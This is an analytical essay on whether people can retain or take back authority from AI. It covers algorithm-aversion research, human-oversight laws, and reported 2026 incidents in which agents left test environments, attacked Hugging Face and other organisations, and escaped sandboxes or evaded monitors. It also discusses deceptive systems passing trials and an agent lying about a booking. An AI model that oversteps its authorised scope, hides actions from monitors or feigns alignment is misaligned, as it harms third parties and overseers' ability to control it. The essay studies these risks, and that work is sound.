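Experiments are more informative when they hold accuracy constant. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered business students a free stress assessment. They told some students that a doctor would make the diagnosis and others that a computer would, and gave both the same accuracy record, 82% to 85%. Of those offered the doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered the computer. The students were deciding whether to use a real service, so this is better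 evidence than poll answers, although it concerns health and predates modern chatbots.

The resistance disappeared in another of their experiments, where the computer supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. Participants in Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) disliked machines making medical, legal and military decisions even when the results were good, but limiting the machine to advice was one change that showed promise in reducing the dislike.

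People may even prefer a machine's advice to a person's. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then revise them after receiving advice. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

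Most of this evidence suggests that people object much more to an AI holding the visible role than to an AI advising the human who holds it. They may accept this second arrangement even if the human has little power. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. Many more chose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference.

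A company that wants to please its customers can therefore keep a human in the visible role and let AI make the decisions. If a clinic replaced its doctor with an equally accurate computer and lost customers at the rate in the stress experiment, it would lose about a third of them. It could avoid the loss by letting the computer make the diagnosis and having the doctor deliver it. In The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, management professors Butler and Spoelstra compare this arrangement to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. An AI-run company with Altman as its public face would reverse this by hiding the machine behind a person. It would satisfy the preference for human leaders that Altman described in July, as long as people didn't notice that the AI was in charge.

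Some people might object if they knew that the human making the decision almost never disagreed with the AI. In the experiments that found people comfortable with AI advice, participants were told that a human still made the decision, but the results don't show how they would react to learning this.

### How long the barriers could last

Recent cases suggest that governments give way when reserving a role for people becomes costly to business. The EU postponed Article 14 before it had applied to anyone. Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then passed a law in 2025 that allows automated decisions in many more cases. Newsom vetoed a broader version of California's employment law in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements". Besides dismissal, that bill covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, which the version he signed leaves out (National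 Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

The federal government could weaken state laws further. President Trump has ordered his attorney general to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". By June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing any state, and Congress had stalled on a national law that would override state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). States had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

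Delaware's rule that directors must be human may also come under pressure. Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, calls it outdated and proposes amending it to let companies choose AI directors. Companies can incorporate in any state, so if one state allowed AI directors, it might attract enough business for others to follow. For now, few companies would gain much by moving, because a human board can already take as much advice from AI as it wants.

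The personhood laws may prove harder to remove. The Regulatory Review criticises them for having no expiry date and no provision for scientific review, and says they close the question permanently. A legislature can repeal any of them, but lawmakers who voted 94–2 for a ban would need a strong reason to reverse it. Barriers also last longer when they protect people who can organise. Unions campaigned for California's law, and doctors and lawyers have an interest in keeping the rules that protect their judgement.

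Preferences may shift more easily than laws, and in either direction. Longoni and colleagues compared a doctor and a computer that were equally accurate and free of charge. If the computer were much cheaper or clearly better, more people would presumably choose it. But in earlier experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. One notorious failure by an AI chief executive might deter boards from appointing another for years.

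Research inside an AI company has fewer of these protections than almost any other role. Customers can't see who chose a research question, and the scientists whose work AI would take over are often building it themselves. Article 14 exempts most of this work, and California's new employment law would apply only if the company used AI to discipline or dismiss the researchers.

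## Whether people could take authority back

Even if laws and public opinion fail to keep a role in human hands, people might be able to take it back later. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI is not in itself a permanent loss of control, since people may still have effective decision rights, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A forecast that AI will run most companies in 2040 is much less alarming if the owners could still take back control.

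People will take authority back from an AI system only if they notice that something is wrong, can stop the system, can do the work without it, and are willing to accept the consequences. Because all four conditions must hold, revocation can be fairly unlikely even when each one looks likely. If a company has a 90% chance of meeting each condition, given that it has met the earlier ones, its chance of taking authority back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 70% each, the chance is about 24%.

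The conditions are easiest to apply when somebody gave the AI its authority in one decision, which they can reverse. Cotra's chief executives never made such a decision. To take their authority back, they would have to start forming their own judgements again, one recommendation at a time, with no obvious day to begin.

### Noticing the problem

AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised several times in 2026. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents left the environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the first recovered action to 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access two days later.

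OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened, recognising the attack only after 11 days, a week after Hugging Face had ended it. When Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI got in touch to ask about the attack, apparently without knowing that the agents were its own. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), and announced its involvement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

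The failure was obvious. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read stored credentials, including some for a security monitoring tool. Outsiders know less about why OpenAI did not act on the warning signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July.

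Other incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that agents also broke into government websites in the United States and Australia. One of the Australian sites was the portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It had been reviewing past activity since July, and some of these incidents probably came to light only because of that review.

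OpenAI reacted much faster in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the incident to 20 September, and the company says it paused training that day. By then its staff were watching for this kind of failure.

All these agents did forbidden things and left traces on other people's computers. An AI that made poor strategic decisions for a company would do neither, so no security tool would raise an alarm.

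### Stopping the system

People were able to stop these incidents once they noticed them, but it is less certain how reliable that ability is. During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some escaped, reaching the live internet and finding ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

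METR and Redwood found further problems in a separate pilot review, including a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

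A training run is also one of the easier things to stop, because it runs on computers the developer controls and nobody else is using the result. Many other systems need a safe state to stop in. Narayanan and Kapoor include fail-safes, which put a machine into such a state when it malfunctions, among the tools for controlling AI. A robotaxi can pull over, but switching off an AI that is balancing an electricity grid could cause a blackout.

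Stopping an AI executive would be technically simple, but it would not undo much. The contracts it had signed would still bind the company, and the factories it had closed would stay closed.

### Doing the work without it

People who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot these growths. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

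Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before they started using it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study does not establish that AI caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues observed ordinary practice instead of running an experiment, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The doctors were also busier. Their total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, which was equally long, and hurried doctors probably miss more. The study also did not test whether the doctors would have recovered their skill if the centres had permanently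 stopped using AI.

With AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A manager deciding whether to withdraw the AI would compare that with the current unaided rate of 22.4% and conclude that withdrawal would mean missing adenomas in 29 more patients per 1,000. She would be right in the short term, even though the same doctors had done better than either figure before they had AI. If using AI caused the decline, it made the AI harder to withdraw even though results had not improved.

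Losing a skill also makes an AI's mistakes harder to notice, because a doctor who misses more growths when working without the AI is less likely to realise that it has missed one. Experienced doctors might regain the skill with practice. But if a profession had stopped training beginners, as Kulveit and his co-authors expect some to do, fewer of its members would have learned the skill in the first place.

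In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally for 11 days. The pause was a small test of whether a company that depends heavily on AI can work without it. OpenAI managed, but the pause was short and the company presumably still had its older models. It also relied on AI agents to find the weaknesses it had to repair before it could resume.

### Bearing the cost

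Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work several times without such a pledge. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped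 the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

| Company | What it held back in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August |
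| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January |

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have delayed OpenAI by a month or two. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which outperforms GPT-6 Astra and costs less to run, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It is also the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests because of the new models' abilities.

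On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. He said that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead.

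Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

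A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that outsiders cannot check any of this, because only Anthropic knows when the training was due to start. In October, the company had already mentioned the delay as a risk to investors in its stock market listing documents. Tech Trenches accepts that something probably slipped, since a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products all autumn, and its shares rose on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

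Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making AI more capable. This gives staff time to find problems before they use it to help build its successor. The wait is slightly longer than OpenAI took to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, but much shorter than the three months or more between Anthropic's earliest breaches and its disclosure of them. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

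### Promises that others could enforce

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks what concrete steps this would require. An open letter from employees of the leading AI companies is also called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can embarrass a company that ignores them, or leave, but a letter does not give them authority over a training run.

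In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the companies regulate themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. The leading company has an interest in everyone slowing down together. This objection counts more against Anthropic setting the rules than against having rules, and Amodei now says that only legislation would make every company comply.

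OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal a few hours after Amodei's November essay. They called for an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Before moving up to the next level, a company would have to show that it had reliable protections against that level's risks. OpenAI says it would rather give up superintelligence than sacrifice human control to build it. According to UA.News, it has not explained what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that exceeded the ceiling.

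The only agreement the companies have signed with the US government is voluntary. On 29 September, six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a single page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire outside auditors. They also agreed to have a committee of independent directors review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and that Trump called it "morally binding".

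The companies have since agreed to have the internal team and outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. These measures could help people notice problems sooner, but none of them commits a company to pausing training or withdrawing a product when an auditor finds one.

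### When other people depend on the system

The pauses are evidence that people can choose to hold AI back while they are still developing it. In the equation for openly giving an AI a role, this means the probability of authorisation can stay below 100% for a while. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a mixed case of choice and capability, because a model that exceeds its authorised scope is arguably too unreliable to count as capable. Anthropic's delay is a clearer example of choice, because the company was not responding to an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei similarly argues that AI's dangers depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

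But each company was mostly delaying a model that its customers did not yet have, and they kept using the existing ones. Taking away a system that people already rely on is much harder, and it gets harder as they forget how to manage without it.

Suppose a retailer lets an AI do its purchasing but keeps its human buyers for a trial period. If something goes wrong, the buyers can take over within a week, and the disruption costs $100,000. Five years later the buyers have left, and the retailer would lose $100,000 a week for the year it needs to hire and train replacements. Revoking the AI's authority now costs $5.2 million. The retailer would sensibly tolerate 52 times as much harm before switching the AI off, although the AI is no worse than it was. If every other retailer has done the same, there are no experienced buyers to hire, and any retailer that switches off its AI alone will lose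 customers to the rest.

A retailer could also replace the AI with one from another supplier. This would be much cheaper than retraining people, and would solve the problem if the fault was limited to the original system. People would regain the choice of AI supplier, but an AI would still make the purchasing decisions.

The AI companies also bore most of the losses from their own pauses. Once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on a system, switching it off would harm patients and customers as well. A government would probably have to make that decision, and governments have already postponed much less disruptive measures, such as the EU's rule on human oversight.

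Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this concern. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they consider a company so big that its failure could "take down civilization with it". It would then be little comfort that careless companies eventually go out of business. One of their examples is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They conclude that such a concentration of power is a bigger problem than AI accidents, and want policy to favour resilience and decentralisation. Switching off one system would be easier in an economy that used many different ones.

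### Limiting power or aligning the system

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather act before people need to take authority back. They describe a chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change their environment, and this leads to a loss of human control. They expect capability to keep growing indefinitely, which leaves two ways to break the chain. People can stop capable systems from acquiring power, or they can try to align the systems so that powerful ones do not act against human interests. They focus mainly on limiting power.

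Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations already limit a system's power by requiring it to perform reliably in less important work before they trust it with serious decisions. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. They also doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build narrow tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

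Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, think this will work only for a time. They explain their view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay they wrote with Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They agree that methods other than alignment can control weaker systems, but they expect these methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They therefore consider alignment extremely important for strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, as well or better, faster and more cheaply.

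People's ability to take authority back depends largely on whether an AI could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Agent-5, the fictional system in *AI 2027*, would pass every trial that an organisation set before promoting it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to help detect deception. These methods are less useful if the system is far more capable than the people and tools examining it. *AI 2027* describes such a gap, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect.

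The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. The agents gained access that nobody had granted them, so limits on power can fail even against systems that are not strongly superhuman. But Hugging Face's own defences ended the attack, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main protection should lie outside the AI system. Alignment also failed, because agents that did what OpenAI intended would have stayed in the test.

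Limiting an AI's power helps people keep the ability to take authority back. A system with few permissions is easier to stop, and people who still make the main decisions keep the skill to make them. Alignment matters most if people can no longer stop the system, because they would then need it to give up authority willingly. Even a perfectly aligned system could not instantly restore skills that doctors had lost, though it might warn them early enough to keep practising.

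For current systems, the two sides agree that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned, and that no AI should have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. *AI 2027* adds that it might make sense to hand over important decisions once developers have rigorously shown that a system is aligned or adequately controlled, but that nobody is close to showing this. If *AI 2027* is right about strongly superhuman systems, developers would need that proof before the handover, because people might be unable to act on anything they learned afterwards.

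## What the two sides disagree about

The two sides disagree about strong AGI, which nobody has built, and about what people should do if somebody builds it. They agree about current AI more than either side expected. In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, but found none. The essay that followed in Asterisk that November listed 11 points that all six writers accepted.

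### What both sides accept

Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI learns to do one task, the people who did it can usually move to another. If AI automates part of AI research, some other part limits the pace, so progress speeds up but not dramatically.

They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it within the next decade. It would learn new tasks faster than displaced workers could, leaving them no new jobs to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would fail in that case. Their disagreement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen is therefore mostly about whether strong AGI will arrive soon, and much less about what it would do.

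All six also think rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous, perhaps catastrophic, if it happened in secret. They want companies to publish their latest capability trends, the constraints they try to build into their models, and their safety incidents. Companies have since done some of this. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have published figures on how much of their research is done by AI.

### What events have overtaken

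In November 2025 all six thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. All three had given dates two to four years earlier when *AI 2027* came out that April.

Their forecasts soon moved back to earlier dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder must handle from three years of human work to one. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. That milestone falls short of strong AGI, but the AI Futures Project expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates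 AI research. Its members have probably given up the expectation they shared with Narayanan and Kapoor a year earlier.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of the project's own scenario, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic by an amount the scenario did not expect for another five months. Both findings could be true, because they measure different things. The speedup at Anthropic is more relevant to whether AI will soon do research alone, but the evidence comes from one company and the estimates span a very wide range.

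The expectation that became outdated fastest was that AI would be unable to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They noted that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted that evidence was growing that agents could do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

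The six writers had also expected AI to remain unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Soon afterwards, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* treated the result as proved on 26 November, by which time Anthropic had cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Alpöge took part in the work, so it doesn't contradict a forecast about independent discovery, and mathematics has unusually clear answers. Even so, few people who expected AI to make no discoveries of its own by 2029 can be as confident now.

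None of the six would be very surprised if AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, and that shared expectation still looks sound. They pointed out that a system can do well on average and still fail in ways no travel agent would, such as getting lost on a website and then lying that it had made the booking. An agent that orders eggs for a café without a stove has a similar weakness.

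### What they still dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think a system's capability depends on its environment as well as its design, so developers would have to improve it through repeated use in the real world, which would limit the pace of development. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop partly because each round of testing on public roads had to be safe enough to allow the next.

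The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It thinks self-driving cars took longer because AI learns less from each example than people do, and it sees no reason for that to always be true. ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and an AI that learned more from each one could use them to understand people and institutions.

This is a good reply for skills with quick feedback. A learner driver who drifts out of lane finds out within a second, but a company that builds a factory in the wrong country may not find out for five years, and better learning won't produce the result sooner. An AI could study thousands of old factory decisions instead, but they would help only if the next decision resembled them. The need for real-world feedback therefore seems more likely to delay an AI chief executive than an AI programmer.

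The two sides also disagree about how much can be learned from good test results. All six expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think we will learn little from this about when AI can replace people, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that there is a gap between tests and real work but think it is smaller, especially for tests of AI research.

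In September 2026 Narayanan applied his view to Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. He expects people will eventually be able to hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but will still do the work between tasks, which is hard to write down. He argues that this has already happened in software, where AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), he said the wider changes were decades away.

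Narayanan (2026) makes one large exception. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argued that his framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In September he added that "full" recursive self-improvement is where people's control over AI could fail. He suggested that governments regulate this closed loop, which he considers a more practical target than the amount of computing power a company uses.

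Narayanan can support that proposal without contradicting his other work. In May he and Kapoor argued against "extraordinary" government intervention in AI, which they said tends to act before any harm has occurred, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. A law against fully automated AI research would act before any harm, but it would restrict the companies creating the danger, and Congress could pass it in the usual way. Still, he is now closer to the AI Futures Project than his reputation suggests.

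The two sides disagree about whether people should ever hand over important decisions to AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen worry more about AI, but they are also more open to an eventual handover, provided developers prove the system safe first. Their openness follows from how capable they expect AI to become. If an AI became far better than people at running a country's economy, keeping people in charge would mean giving up large gains. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become that much better than people, so they see much less to gain from a handover. Narayanan calls the human bottleneck "essential for remaining in control".

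By November 2026 this argument had a name, "Handoverism". Mowshowitz says the question behind it is how people who build very powerful AI could avoid handing power to it, and whether they should build it if they can't. Many critics accused Anthropic of planning a handover, and Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has no plan at all. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams, but he thought avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to change course.

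### Dividing up a disagreement

The equation for openly giving an AI a role lets us estimate how much of a disagreement is about capability and how much is about choice. Suppose two people forecast whether a large company will openly appoint an AI chief executive by 2045. The numbers in this example are invented.

The first forecaster gives a 0.9 chance that a capable system will exist and a 0.5 chance that, if it does, some company will authorise it. Her forecast is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The second forecaster's numbers are 0.3 and 0.2, so his forecast is 0.06. The two forecasts differ by 0.39.

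How much of the gap comes from capability depends on which of his views she adopts first. If she adopts his view of capability first, her forecast falls from 0.45 to 0.15, and adopting his view of authorisation then lowers it to 0.06. If she starts with authorisation, her forecast falls to 0.18, and capability accounts for only the remaining drop of 0.12, to 0.06.

| Which number she changes first | Fall due to capability | Fall due to authorisation |
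|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Authorisation | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.21 | 0.18 |

On average, capability accounts for 0.21 of the gap and choice for 0.18. But capability's share is 77% using the first order and 31% using the second. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so each side could report the one that supports its position.

The order in which the two differences are applied matters because they reinforce each other. Adopting only her view of capability would add 0.12 to his forecast of 0.06, and adopting only her view of authorisation would add 0.09. Those sum to 0.21, and the remaining 0.18 of the gap appears only when both views change together. Averaging the two orders splits that 0.18 equally between the differences, which is fair but arbitrary.

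The forecasters could avoid the problem by comparing ratios. Her probability for a capable system is 3 times his, and her probability for authorisation is 2.5 times his, so her forecast is 7.5 times his in either order. By this measure, they differ slightly more about capability. Either way, the calculation needs both numbers from each forecaster, and forecasters answering the Metaculus question about AI chief executives give only the final probability.

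### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing forecasts about AI to work out together why they disagreed, a method called "adversarial collaboration". Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the findings in March 2024 in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

Half the participants were concerned about AI and half were sceptical. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

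The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The concerned group's median fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the discussion.

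They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, they expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5%, to about 21.5 points.

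A low figure was partly inevitable. If both groups had known of an upcoming event that would settle the matter, they would probably have disagreed less to begin with. But the groups also cared about different evidence, so what persuaded one might not persuade the other. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about progress in alignment, while the sceptics looked for evidence of AI seeking power or helping to develop lethal technologies.

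The catastrophe forecasts are a poor guide to whether humans will keep authority, because a world in which AI ran every company and people lived well would not count as a catastrophe. Two other questions are more useful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically important fields. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

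Judging by the participants' reasons, much of the 405-year gap between the two groups' dates reflects disagreement about capability rather than human choice. The groups disagreed about when AI would go far beyond people in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. Some sceptics thought that AI would need physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, and that many tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to danger, which is largely a matter of choice.

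The question also combined very different futures. One reader of the results asked whether it covered people deferring to AI advisers that really represented their interests. If it did, people could give the same answer, 2045, whether they expected a willing handover, a gradual loss of influence or an AI seizing power.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's mind in the institute's earlier, larger tournament either, although specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments. The institute also planned a related project in which AI experts would help build a tree of linked forecasts to find more informative questions. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration won't have answers until 2030.

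The sceptics typically distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 demonstrated at least part of what worried the other group, though it didn't prove that AI can copy itself or resist being shut down. The institute's 2026 survey used a different panel, so it can't show whether the original sceptics changed their minds.

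In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the two camps hold contradictory worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to the people who hold it. They would probably not be surprised by how little the participants changed their views. But they may underestimate how much evidence can persuade people. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecast dates by years, both earlier and later, and Narayanan has named a development that would invalidate his framework.

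### Where capability and choice overlap

The calculation with two forecasters assumes that capability and choice are separate. They overlap in at least three ways, and the largest overlap is reliability. Suppose an AI that buys stock for a retailer saves $10 on each order but makes a $1 million mistake once in 50,000 orders. The mistakes cost an average of $20 an order, so the retailer refuses to use it. The retailer refuses because the AI isn't good enough, though a reporter might describe the decision as human reluctance.

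A system might also be good enough without anyone being able to show it. If a board wanted to be 95% confident that an AI would badly misjudge fewer than 1 in 100 major decisions, it would need to see about 300 in a row without a serious mistake. At 20 major decisions a year, that would take 15 years. Several companies could pool their records, but they would still have to wait to learn whether each decision had been a mistake.

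This affects who appears to be right about the dispute. Suppose the second forecaster got 0.06 by multiplying three probabilities: a 0.6 chance that AI will be able to run a large company, a 0.5 chance that someone could then demonstrate this, and a 0.2 chance that a board would then appoint it. If he counts the demonstration as part of capability, his numbers are 0.3 for capability and 0.2 for authorisation, as before. If he counts it as part of authorisation, they are 0.6 and 0.1.

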